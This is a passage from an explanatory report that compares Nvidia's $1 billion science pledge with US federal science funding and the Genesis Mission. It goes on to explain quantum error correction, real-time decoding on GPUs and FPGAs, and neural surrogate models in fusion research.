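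More recent work is harder to separate from the pledge. In August 2026 Nvidia joined an NSF programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will share computing among institutions that could not afford much alone. Nvidia says the hubs will resemble its partnership with the University of Florida and may use their own machines, cloud computing or both. The programme is so similar to the university part of the pledge that Nvidia could reasonably deliver some of the $1 billion through the hubs. That would be double counting only if Nvidia had already announced the same resources under another total.

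The pledge is less likely to include the Argonne supercomputers. At the assumed $40,000 per GPU, the hardware for Solstice would cost $4 billion, four times the whole pledge. Equinox would fit within the pledge at $400 million, but Nvidia announced it a year earlier.

The starting date also affects the count. If Nvidia made its commitment in July, as EconoTimes reports, the $1 billion could include its work on the first 278 projects, which the department selected that month. Microsoft and Google accounted for $100 million of the department's July total, so Nvidia's share was at most roughly $700 million.

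Two months after the summit, Nvidia has described some of its work but has not published an account of what it has delivered. Buck gave the number of projects and said that Nvidia researchers are building open models to help correct errors in quantum computers and detect the state of qubits, a quantum computer's basic units of information. Nvidia also released its free Nemotron package for scientists in November. EconoTimes does not report any GPU-hours, donated machines, university recipients or value for this work. Little of the pledge would be due yet. At an even pace, Nvidia would have delivered about $33 million by early December if it started in October, or about $75 million if it started in late July.

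## Whether company pledges add to federal science funding

A pledge adds to science if scientists end up with more resources than they would otherwise have had. Nvidia's computing could do this for one laboratory but not for the country as a whole, because a professor may receive free GPU time in the same year that a federal agency cancels the grant that pays her students. Whether the pledge adds to science therefore depends on what the government spends. Since late 2025, the administration has announced several large totals for AI in science, but some combine federal and company money, and others include money that agencies already had.

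### The first Genesis awards

Trump's executive order gave the Genesis Mission no money, since only Congress can do that. The Department of Energy still announced $320 million in awards in December 2025 and a $293 million competition in March 2026. Critics argue that most of this was existing research money under a new name.

The December awards are good evidence for the argument. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) found that the awards combined new initiatives with AI projects the department had already planned, and that the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Trump returned to office. About a quarter of the money, $79 million, went to SciDAC, a programme that has paired computing specialists with other scientists since 2001. Another $16 million was for work connected with DIII-D, a fusion facility in San Diego that has operated since the 1980s.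 The American Science Cloud and ModCon, the parts most closely tied to the new platform, together received $70 million.

Critics of the March competition say the department took money from its own offices' research budgets, called it Genesis funding, and made the scientists those offices usually support compete for it. A fusion researcher could still get a grant, they say, but only by proposing a project that used AI and beating a much larger field of applicants.

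*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, largely supports this account. It traces most of the money in both rounds to the department's regular annual budget, including work the Office of Science was already funding, and to money the laboratories set aside for their own research ideas. IFP wants Congress to give the programme more money once its goals are clearer, so it has no obvious reason to understate what the programme has received.

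Some of the money was new. A budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons agency. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, said the law helped start the programme. Even if the department spent all $265 million on these two rounds, at least $348 million came from other sources.

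The $613 million does not measure how much federal research spending grew. The department described the December awards as "investments" and the March competition as "funding", and neither word implies an increase in its budget. Departments routinely use existing budgets for new priorities, and giving a fusion project the Genesis name does not make it a different project. Researchers whose work has no use for AI lose out. Gil rejects the charge that his office diverts research funds. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he praised Congress in April for its "fantastic support" of the programme while asking for more.

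### The $5 billion federal commitment

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the programme. It named agencies including the Department of Energy, the NSF, NASA, the Department of Defense and the departments responsible for health, veterans, transport, farming and public lands. The White House did not break the total down by agency or year.

Kratsios told the House science committee the same day that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) likewise describes an effort to steer research dollars towards AI projects and individual scientists, so both accounts describe a transfer within a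 shrinking total.

The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and in July Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2027. Agencies could be sure only of money that Congress had already given them, mostly for 2026. The Defense Department planned to provide over $200 million of its share from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later. If other agencies planned a similar split, most of the $5 billion depended on future decisions by Congress.

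The total may also include contributions other than money, since the White House lists datasets and research facilities alongside awards. NASA, for example, is offering more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, and the Department of Veterans Affairs is offering health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program. The government paid to collect these data over many years. The announcement describes the data and computing that the programme needs as "resources that already exist", but it does not say whether the agencies assigned them a dollar value.

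Old data can still be worth a lot to scientists who could not use them before. Staff have to clean the records, put them in a common format and protect patients' privacy, and Gil says a huge amount of this work remains. These staff need salaries, so a dataset counted towards the $5 billion may require new spending before scientists can use it.

### The $6 billion announced on October 8

The October summit produced another total. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency, puts the package at more than $6 billion. Its main items, together with two sets of awards that the Department of Energy announced the same day, come to about $6.2 billion:

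| Item | Amount | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and computing for the Genesis Mission | $2.4 billion | 11 companies |
| Virtual models of cells and biological systems | $1.8 billion | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Department of Energy and Biohub |
| Scientific computing and training in Georgia | $1 billion | Universities, industry and the state |
| X-Labs Consortium, for multidisciplinary research teams | Over $310 million | Industry and philanthropies |
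| Competition to build fault-tolerant quantum computers | $215 million | Department of Energy |
| Phase II awards | $159 million | Department of Energy |
| Genesis Mission Fellowship | $100 million | Department of Energy |
| Scientific instruments and autonomous laboratories | Over $100 million | NSF and Department of Energy |
| Early-career awards | $96 million | Department of Energy |

Companies and philanthropies account for $2.7 billion of this, or about 44%. Clearly federal items come to about $670 million, or 11%. The remaining $2.8 billion is for the biology and Georgia projects, which involve several kinds of partner, and IANS doesn't break down the funding by partner type. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund Biohub, a research nonprofit. The partners had committed part of the biology money before the summit.

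IANS does not name the companies in the Georgia project, but Nvidia joined a similar NSF programme of regional computing hubs in August. If Nvidia is also supplying the Georgia project and counts that work towards its pledge, the same chips would be counted twice in the $6.2 billion, once in the companies' $2.4 billion and once in Georgia's $1 billion.

Some of the federal items are routine. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) lists 67 early-career awards, 48 to university scientists and 19 to scientists at national laboratories. The department has run this competition since 2010. In 2024 it made 91 awards worth $138 million, so the round announced in October 2026 was smaller. The department also announced $30 million over three years for four robotics test sites, which may already be included in the item for instruments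 and autonomous laboratories.

Adding the July and October totals does not show that science gained $11 billion. Both totals could include the Phase II awards, because the Department of Energy is one of the agencies behind the $5 billion. The totals also cover different periods, and neither subtracts the cuts the administration was seeking elsewhere.

### The federal science budget

Three agencies provide much of the federal money for university research and the science laboratories. The NIH pays for medical research, the NSF for most other basic science at universities, and the Department of Energy's Office of Science for physics, materials, computing and large shared instruments. The administration asked Congress to cut all three for fiscal 2026, and Congress refused:

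| Agency | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | $27.5 billion | $48.7 billion |
| NSF | $3.9 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Office of Science | $7.1 billion | $8.4 billion |

The $7.1 billion requested for the Office of Science was about 14% below its 2025 budget of $8.2 billion. Deborah Ross, a Democrat on the House science committee, gave a lower figure for the proposed cut, 7%, according to Zhang's 2025 report.

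The administration requested $4.0 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027, a cut of about 55%. It also requested $1.2 billion for a new Department of Energy office for AI and quantum technology, which would support the Genesis Mission and build new AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). A draft from the Senate's spending committee would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three existing offices.

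The House and Senate disagree about the rest of the science budget. In November, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the Senate draft would give the NSF and NASA's science programmes modest increases, while the House committee backed cuts of 20% to the NSF and 17% to NASA's science programmes. In early December Congress had not settled the budget, and a stopgap law was keeping agencies at their 2026 funding levels until December 11.

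Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the NSF's standing within the executive branch collapsed over the past 20 years but that the spending committees "never stopped defending it". Widder has advocated for the agency for much of his career, and he criticizes its friends as well as its opponents. The 2026 figures support his claim about the committees, since Congress gave the NSF more than twice what Trump requested.

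However, money that Congress budgets for science may not reach laboratories. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency was holding up, and about large gaps between its planned and actual spending for 2026. He said he did not know the details. According to federal records described in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026), DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, initiated grant terminations across the agency, and the White House also flagged awards to cut.

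That is why some science advocates care about the wording of the 2027 bills as well as the amounts. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that, without stronger legal protections, the administration could keep delaying and redirecting research money. The foundation campaigns against the cuts, but the delayed and cancelled NSF grants give its warning some support.

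### Nvidia's pledge on the same scale

Taken at face value and spread evenly, Nvidia's $200 million a year compares with the federal figures as follows:

| Federal amount | Per year | Nvidia's $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| NIH budget, 2026 | $48.7 billion | 0.4% |
| NSF budget, 2026 | $8.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Office of Science budget, 2026 | $8.4 billion | 2.4% |
| Cut to the NSF that Trump requested for 2027 | $4.8 billion | 4% |
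| Cut to the NSF that the House committee backed for 2027 | $1.8 billion | 11% |

The five-year pledge is slightly larger than the NSF grants that members of Congress said were on hold in July, and smaller than one year of the House committee's proposed cut. If Congress adopted that cut, a year of Nvidia's support would replace about one dollar in nine of the lost funding, and researchers could spend it only on what Nvidia chose to provide.

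The pledge is larger relative to federal spending on AI for science. At $200 million a year, it is more than two-fifths of the $468 million that the Senate draft would allow annually for Genesis work. If all 11 companies spread their $2.4 billion in pledges over five years, they would provide $480 million a year, about the same as the Senate's figure. The pledges could therefore add substantially to the Genesis Mission's resources but little to those of federal science as a whole. If the Senate's budget prevails, US scientists would probably have more total support with the pledge than without it. If the House's budget prevails, they would have less than in 2026, even counting all of Nvidia's money.

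### What company computing cannot pay for

Most research grants pay mainly for people. Suppose a chemistry group has a federal grant of $200,000 a year and spends $170,000 on a PhD student and a postdoctoral researcher, $20,000 on materials and $10,000 on computing. If the grant ends and a company offers $200,000 in compute credits, the group can use 20 times as much computing, but it can no longer pay the two people who would have used it.

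Nvidia's pledge includes some staff time, but the company's engineers don't replace graduate students. Graduate students learn to do research by working on a project for several years, then take those skills to universities, companies and laboratories.

Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers because it lacked funding. The limit began in 2024, before Trump's second term, so the recent cuts cannot have caused it, but it does show that even a computer science department can be short of researchers rather than computers. Yu also said that many professors, especially those with a Chinese background, rely on the NSF because they regard its money as more neutral.

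Instruments are another gap, because Nvidia does not make particle accelerators, electron microscopes or the powerful X-ray sources that biologists use to work out the shapes of proteins. IFP points out that Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting those structures. The computing came after several decades of public spending on experiments. Donated computers could not have produced the same result in the 1970s, because the data did not yet exist.

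The length of funding also matters, because much basic research has no obvious use when it starts, and a group may need several grants in a row before it finds anything. Phase I teams have nine months. Nvidia's pledge runs for five years, longer than many grants, but scientists don't yet know whether a particular group can count on it for that long. IFP favours the Genesis Mission but warns the Department of Energy against folding all its small, early investments into it, citing the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example of what such investments can lead to.

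Commenting on the March competition, Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Joe Biden, welcomed the money for Genesis but worried that it came alongside a proposal to cut the NSF by more than half. He thought the NSF does a different job from the agency that runs Genesis, and that later advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists whom the NSF supports.

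### Whether private computing frees public money

Supporters of the pledge can reasonably reply that if Nvidia provides the computing, agencies and universities can spend what they save on students and instruments. It would then not matter that the gift itself can't be used to pay salaries.

The chemistry group would save at most $10,000, even if it received $1 million in credits, because that is all it was spending on computing. It would save nothing if it already had free time on a national laboratory's supercomputer. Groups that rent a lot of cloud computing, most likely AI researchers, would save much more. The funder also has to let the group keep the money it saves and spend it on something else.

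A whole department could save more. The government paid for the Summit and Sierra supercomputers through contracts worth $325 million. If companies pay to build a machine of that size, the Department of Energy could in principle spend the money it saves on research grants. It would still have to pay for any lease, electricity and staff, and it may give the companies part of the machine's computing time.

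The administration's 2027 budget request did not follow this pattern. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for an office that would build more AI supercomputers and proposed cutting the NSF's budget by $4.8 billion, though the NSF pays for many of the students and long-term projects that the savings are supposed to help. It wrote the request months before Nvidia announced its pledge, so it could not have been responding to that pledge. But companies were already promising in 2025 to share the cost of laboratory machines, and the request shows no sign of moving public money from computing to people.

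Private support can also draw public money to the projects that companies back. In the open-models project with Ai2, the NSF contributed almost as much as Nvidia, from its research infrastructure budget. That may have been a good use of the money, but it left less for other equipment, such as microscopes. Phase II awards are similar because each team needs an industry partner and the government pays much of the remaining cost. Companies in the Genesis Mission Consortium also expect something in return. According to IFP, they benefit from access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure, which public employees have to spend time providing.

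Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported in June that Gil wanted Congress to appropriate more for research and to establish the Genesis Mission in law. By November companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, but he still told FedScoop, "We are limited by funding". Officials usually ask for bigger budgets for their programmes, but Gil also has a strong interest in praising the company partnerships, so his statement is fairly good evidence that they have not replaced public funding.

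The fiscal 2028 budget request, due in early 2027, will be the administration's first since Nvidia announced the pledge. If officials intend to use savings on computing to support students and instruments, the request should include more money for both.

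## Quantum computing and what Nvidia's chips do for it

Nvidia makes no quantum processors, but it has a commercial reason to help quantum computing, the only scientific field for which its pledge earmarks support. Engineers need conventional computers to design and tune a quantum processor and to identify errors while it runs, and GPUs are good at much of this work. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NVIDIA announces new quantum-integrated computing architecture* (2025), Huang predicted that every future supercomputer would be based on GPUs. If laboratories attach quantum processors to such machines, Nvidia can sell chips no matter which quantum company succeeds.

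### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, with a number attached to each possibility, and a measurement turns the combination into a 0 or 1. Describing two qubits takes four such numbers, describing three takes eight, and describing 50 takes about a million billion. A quantum program changes these numbers at each step, and its designer arranges the steps so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. This works for only some problems. The most promising for science is calculating how electrons behave in molecules and materials.

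Stray heat, an imperfect control pulse or a neighbouring qubit can easily disturb a qubit. *TCBP-JOBS* (Howe, Maurya et al., 2026), a paper by Nvidia researchers, puts the failure rate at around one in 1,000 operations, while useful programs need one in 10 billion or lower. At one in 1,000, a program of 1,000 operations would finish without an error only about 37% of the time.

A conventional computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and measuring it directly destroys its combination of 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Surface Code* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains how engineers get round this. They spread the information over several qubits, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. They then measure only whether qubits 1 and 2 match and whether 2 and 3 do. If an error flips qubit 1, the first pair stops matching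 but the second still does, so the engineers know which qubit to correct. Neither measurement reveals whether the stored value is 0 or 1, so the combination survives.

This simple code corrects flips between 0 and 1, but it makes the stored information more vulnerable to phase errors, which change how the two parts of the combination relate to each other. The surface code protects against both kinds of error. It uses a square grid of data qubits, with *d* on each side, and measuring qubits between them that repeatedly compare neighbouring data qubits. The whole grid of physical (hardware) qubits stores one logical qubit, the protected unit that a program uses. The number *d* is the code distance, the smallest number of errors that can change the stored value without causing a mismatch between neighbours.

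### How larger codes reduce errors

For the surface code, the logical error rate falls roughly in proportion to

(*p* / *p*_th)^((*d* + 1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate and *p*_th is the threshold, the physical error rate below which a larger code helps. The exponent is the number of errors needed to mislead the correction. At distance 7, three errors leave enough evidence to reconstruct the stored value, but four can make the wrong value look more likely. The chance of four independent errors is proportional to *p*⁴.

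Zhang and Chen put the threshold at around 1% when every step of the process can go wrong. The table uses that threshold and a physical error rate of 0.1%, so *p*/*p*_th is 0.1.

| Code distance *d* | Exponent (*d* + 1)/2 | Relative logical error rate | Physical qubits (2*d*² − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.001 | 49 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0001 | 97 |

A real code's error rates are these rates multiplied by a constant that depends on the hardware, so the table is better for comparing code sizes than for predicting any one code's error rate. Each step up in distance cuts errors tenfold. If the constant were 1, a rate of one in 10 billion would take distance 19 and 721 physical qubits for each logical qubit. When *p* is above the threshold, larger codes have higher logical error rates. At a *p* of 2%, each step would double the rate.

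Google Quantum AI and collaborators tested the rule on a 105-qubit processor in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Their distance-7 code used 97 qubits, plus four to help remove one kind of error. It failed in 0.143% of correction cycles, and its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. Each step up in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, which implies a physical error rate a little under half the threshold.

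Better qubits would greatly reduce the number needed. If errors kept falling by a factor of 2.14 per step, Google would need distance 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits to reach one failure in 10 billion cycles. If they fell by a factor of ten per step from the same starting point, it would need distance 23 and about 1,060 qubits. Both estimates assume that errors stay independent. In a separate test with a simpler code, bursts of errors hit many qubits simultaneously about once an hour, and the team did not know why.

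IBM's hardware has since produced a more limited result. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical errors fell on an IBM Nighthawk processor as the code grew. The experimenters enlarged the code in only one direction at a time, keeping the code distance in the other direction at 3, so each enlargement improved protection against only one type of error.

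### Why the decoder has to be fast

The comparisons between qubits produce a pattern of matches and mismatches called a syndrome. A decoder is a program on a conventional computer that works out which errors probably caused the pattern. Many sets of errors can produce the same syndrome, so finding the most likely set can take a lot of computing.

The time a decoder has depends on the type of qubit. Google and IBM use superconducting qubits, which are tiny electrical circuits cooled close to absolute zero. These can produce a new syndrome about every microsecond. Processors that use trapped ions or neutral atoms can take a few milliseconds, so the decoder has thousands of times longer.

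For some operations, the computer can record the corrections and apply them to the final answer. Useful programs also contain operations whose next step depends on a measurement made partway through. *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* explains that the computer cannot rely on such a measurement until it has decoded the errors, so decoding has to happen while the program runs.

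A decoder that falls behind soon brings the program to a halt. If the decoder takes two microseconds to process each microsecond of data, a program that reaches its first decision after one millisecond has to wait another millisecond for the decoder to catch up. The qubits still need error correction during the wait, so new syndromes keep arriving. If each later decision follows at once, the waits grow to two milliseconds, then four, then eight, and the 20th lasts almost nine minutes.

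A decoder can also process data as fast as it arrives but return each result after a delay. Longer delays slow the program and leave the logical qubits exposed to errors for longer. When Google Quantum AI decoded a distance-5 code in real time, the decoder kept pace for up to a million cycles, with an average delay of 63 microseconds, or about 57 cycles. The team decoded the larger distance-7 code afterwards, not in real time.

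### Nvidia's quantum tools

CUDA-Q is Nvidia's open-source platform for programming quantum computers and simulating them on GPUs. NVQLink, which Nvidia launched in October 2025, connects GPUs to the electronics that control a quantum processor. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a programmer can use both to write one program that runs split across ordinary processors, GPUs and the control electronics.

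They measured a maximum of 3.96 microseconds for a message to cross NVQLink and return. That is nearly four cycles of a fast superconducting processor before any decoding starts. Nvidia designed the link for tasks that can tolerate delays of tens of microseconds, so it suits some jobs on these processors but not the most urgent ones. In March 2026 the Advanced Quantum Testbed (2026) at Berkeley Lab described connecting its own quantum processor through NVQLink to a DGX Spark, a desktop-sized Nvidia computer.

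Nvidia also trains neural networks to help with decoding. Its Ising pre-decoders remove errors that affect only a few neighbouring qubits, leaving fewer for a conventional decoder to handle. Howe and colleagues report that this reduces delay and logical errors. For a distance-31 colour code, an alternative to the surface code, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 347.

Caldwell and colleagues also estimated how much computing a full AI decoder would need. They assumed a network with 25 million parameters that performs two calculations per parameter, a million times a second. That comes to 50 teraflops for each logical qubit, or 5 petaflops for 100 logical qubits. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other tasks, for a total of 50 petaflops. Three Blackwell GPUs could supply that at the peak speed Nvidia advertises for 4-bit numbers, though real programs rarely reach it. A conventional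 decoder might need only 200 teraflops for a program of a million steps. Quantum computers of this size would therefore bring Nvidia few chip sales, and its interest probably depends on much larger machines.

GPUs can also help with calibration. A qubit's behaviour drifts, so operators have to keep measuring it and adjusting the control pulses, and a decoder needs current error rates to judge which errors are likely. Howe and colleagues built a model that learns these rates from recorded syndromes. When the decoder started by treating all errors as equally likely, its logical error rate was 9 to 27 times what it achieved with the true rates. About ten seconds of learning reduced that to 1.4 to 1.8 times, and 15 minutes on one GPU brought it within 2–3%. The model updates the decoder's error rates, but engineers still have to tune the qubits themselves.

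GPUs also help engineers design quantum chips. Nvidia describes a simulation in which Berkeley Lab modelled the electromagnetic fields across an entire quantum chip, using 6,724 GPUs on its Perlmutter supercomputer. Before a chip is made, such a simulation can show whether a signal meant for one qubit will disturb another.

### What GPU decoders have achieved

On November 16, 2026, Nvidia announced an algorithm that makes decoding for error-correction research up to 13,000 times faster. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*, says the comparison is with "existing methods", which is too broad. The figure comes from comparing the algorithm with one of the slowest, most thorough settings of Tesseract, a highly accurate Google decoder that runs on ordinary processors. Against Tesseract's faster settings, the algorithm was 10 to 7,400 times faster.

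The practical benefit for researchers is still large, because they have to simulate and decode millions of runs to compare error-correcting codes. Howe and colleagues decoded 24.2 million runs in 45 minutes on one Nvidia GB200 GPU, while Tesseract would have needed about 12 weeks on a 64-core server. The new algorithm was about as accurate as Tesseract at physical error rates of 0.1% to 0.4% but less accurate at 0.05% and below, so it may become less attractive as qubits improve.

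The algorithm is much too slow to correct errors in a superconducting processor as it runs. It took 4.08 milliseconds to decode 12 rounds of the gross code, a newer code that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones. A superconducting processor could produce those rounds in about 12 microseconds, 340 times faster. The researchers recommend the algorithm for neutral-atom and trapped-ion processors instead.

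Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) built much of such a system, described in *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms*. A camera photographs the atoms, a specialised chip turns the image into measurements, and a GPU decodes them. For a distance-7 surface code, the result was ready an average of 0.76 milliseconds after the camera exposure ended, within the atoms' millisecond-scale cycle. Reading and preparing the image took about half that time, so a faster GPU could remove only part of the delay. The team decoded simulated errors and had not yet used the results to control the atoms.

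Cheaper GPUs are sometimes the better choice. *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs* (Markidis, Pennati and Peng, 2026) compared a consumer graphics card, the RTX 5080, with Nvidia's GH200 data-centre chip. The card reached 91% of the GH200's highest throughput and typically returned corrections 8.9 times sooner. It sold for about $1,000 at launch, so some university groups could do useful decoding research without a large donation of data-centre computing.

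### The case for dedicated decoding chips

Many laboratories decode with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, or with chips built only for decoding. These can sit inside the control electronics and start work as soon as a measurement arrives. In *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2026), Caune, Skoric and colleagues put an FPGA decoder into the control system of a superconducting processor and ran an eight-qubit experiment with up to 25 rounds of decoding. According to a review, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the decoder's delay was less than a microsecond, but the team used small codes and performed no logical operations.

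FPGAs' decoding times are also more predictable. A single late result can hold up a whole program, so the slowest decoding times matter as well as the average. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) reports an FPGA decoder that, when errors are rare, could approach the speed superconducting processors need. But its prototype connection took 34 microseconds and would need to be replaced with a much faster one.

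| Work | Chips | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caune and colleagues | FPGA | Decoding one round in an eight-qubit experiment | Under 1 microsecond |
| Caldwell and colleagues | GPU | Sending a message to the GPU and back, without decoding | At most 3.96 microseconds |
| Wang and colleagues | FPGA and GPU | End of camera exposure to decoded result | 0.76 milliseconds on average |
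| Howe and colleagues | GPU | Decoding 12 rounds of the gross code | 4.08 milliseconds |

The main argument for GPUs is their flexibility. R&D World notes that specialised chips can be expensive to develop and hard to reprogram. Researchers are still inventing codes and decoders, and they can change a GPU program in an afternoon. For now, the best choice for a superconducting machine is probably an FPGA for the urgent decoding and GPUs for simulation, calibration and testing new codes. Future GPU decoders may be fast enough to do the urgent decoding too.

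### Fermilab's design work

In September 2026 Nvidia added CUDA-Q Logical, software for planning programs on fault-tolerant quantum computers, which do not exist yet. A planner has to choose an algorithm, an error-correcting code and a type of hardware, and changing one alters what the other two require. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work*, reports that a Fermilab team explored combinations of these choices in three weeks. Anna Grassellino, the laboratory's chief technology officer, said the work would normally have taken about five months.

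That is roughly a sevenfold gain, but the five months is Grassellino's estimate of the usual time. Fermilab does not appear to have had a second team do the same work with older tools. The software sped up the comparison of designs, but nobody has built any of them yet. The software is open source, so Fermilab did not need the pledge to use it.

Another user, Iceberg Quantum, worked with the hardware company Diraq and estimated that 150,000 physical qubits could provide 1,000 logical ones. Nvidia says this is about ten times fewer than previous estimates but does not say whose. Each logical qubit would need 150 physical qubits, compared with 721 in the surface-code example, though the two calculations may assume different error rates.

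Fermilab will also work with Nvidia and IBM on a shared platform for studying error correction and scientific applications. The three announced plans in November to connect Nvidia's DGX B200 systems to IBM quantum computers. Nvidia has not said whether its contribution counts towards the $1 billion.

### Nvidia's stakes in quantum companies

In September 2025, three US quantum companies announced investments from Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures:

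| Company | Headquarters | Type of qubit | Size of the whole funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum | Colorado | Trapped ions | $600 million |
| PsiQuantum | California | Photons (particles of light) | $1 billion |
| QuEra | Massachusetts | Neutral atoms | Over $230 million |

Other investors supplied much of this money, and Nvidia did not publish its share. The list may be incomplete, because companies do not always disclose small or recent investments. Quantinuum and QuEra use the slower kinds of qubit, for which GPU decoders already look practical.

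There is no evidence that Nvidia counts any of these stakes in the pledge. It bought them a year before the announcement, and EconoTimes's summary of Nvidia's December description of the pledge does not mention shares.

### The Quantum Genesis Q competition

The Department of Energy is funding quantum hardware separately. On September 17, 2026, it launched the Quantum Genesis Q competition, which offers up to $215 million to US companies that reach set milestones towards a fault-tolerant quantum computer useful to science, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*. Bracken (2026), in *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*, reports that the department also announced a testbed for checking such machines. Entrants could use Nvidia's GPUs for decoding, and the companies in which Nvidia holds shares could enter.

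The target date is 2028, but sources differ on the target number of logical qubits. In June the Department of Energy described it as "numbering in the low hundreds", for work in chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics. Quantum Computing Report gave a range of 150 to 250 that month. After the launch, *DOE $215M Q Competition* (Ivezic, 2026) gave a target of 100 or more. The department may have lowered its target over the summer, or 100 may be the minimum for entrants.

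A quantum computer's usefulness depends on its error rate as well as its number of logical qubits. A machine with 100 logical qubits that fails after 1,000 operations is far less useful than one that lasts for a million. In *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (2026), Ivezic points out that the department has named eight scientific problems for judging the machines but has published no benchmarks for them. He also found gaps between the plans and estimates of the resources the problems would need.

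Experiments so far give more reason to doubt the date. By May 2026, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, Google had shown that a larger code protects stored information better, Quantinuum had corrected errors during logical operations on a small code, and QuEra had operated 48 logical qubits with error detection. Detection alone only lets researchers discard faulty runs, and in a long program almost every run would contain a fault. A winning machine would have to combine these achievements at a larger scale. As of October 2025, Caldwell and colleagues knew of no demonstration of decoding for about 100 logical qubits over a million logical instructions.

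Newer codes make the 2028 target less far-fetched than it would be with the surface code. At 721 physical qubits per logical qubit, the surface code would need 72,100 physical qubits for 100 logical ones, nearly 700 times as many as Google's processor had in 2024. Nine blocks of the gross code, a newer design, would store 108 logical qubits in 2,592 physical ones, though with weaker protection and not counting the hardware needed to compute with them. The gross code also needs connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a superconducting chip. The prize money is too small to pay for much of the work on such problems. PsiQuantum's 2025 funding round alone was more than four times the competition's whole budget, so private investors will probably have to pay for most of it.

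## Whether more computing speeds up research in medicine, energy and materials

Huang promised that the pledge would speed up breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials. Quantum computers may one day help with all three, but for the next few years most computing in these fields will run on ordinary processors and GPUs. Extra computing can shorten a calculation that a team would have done anyway. It can also improve predictions enough that the team needs fewer experiments, which usually saves more time because an experiment can take weeks or months.

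### Energy: replacing a slow calculation

Fusion engineers rely on simulation because test machines are rare and expensive. They can speed up a simulation by training a neural network to imitate it. They run the full simulation many times with different inputs, train the network on the results, and use it to estimate new cases. The network, called a surrogate, is much faster because it skips most of the physics calculations, but it is reliable only for cases similar to its training data.

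In 2025 the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Oak Ridge and Commonwealth Fusion Systems presented a surrogate model called HEAT-ML for SPARC, the fusion machine that Nvidia is helping to model. The hot plasma in SPARC can damage any surface it strikes directly, so engineers need to know which parts of the wall are shielded by others. The existing program, HEAT, takes about 30 minutes to work this out for one case. The team trained HEAT-ML on about 1,000 HEAT simulations, and it gives an estimate in a few milliseconds.

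The training runs would have taken about 500 hours one after another, so a surrogate is worth building only if engineers will use it often. Comparing a million cases would take 57 years with HEAT, but less than an hour and a half with HEAT-ML, which takes five milliseconds per case.

SPARC was still under construction, so the team could check HEAT-ML only against HEAT. Any mistake in HEAT's physics would carry over to HEAT-ML. HEAT-ML also covers only 15 tiles near the bottom of the machine, where the heat is most intense.

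Another 2025 result has experimental support. A team led by MIT studied how to shut down the plasma in TCV, a fusion device in Lausanne, Switzerland. Operators have to lower the current carefully because a sudden loss of control can damage the machine. The team combined physics equations with a neural network and trained the model on 311 pulses, or short runs of the device, only five of them at high performance. It then used the model to design safer shutdowns, which brought statistically significant improvements when tested on TCV. The model also worked in a test in which the team raised the current by 20%.

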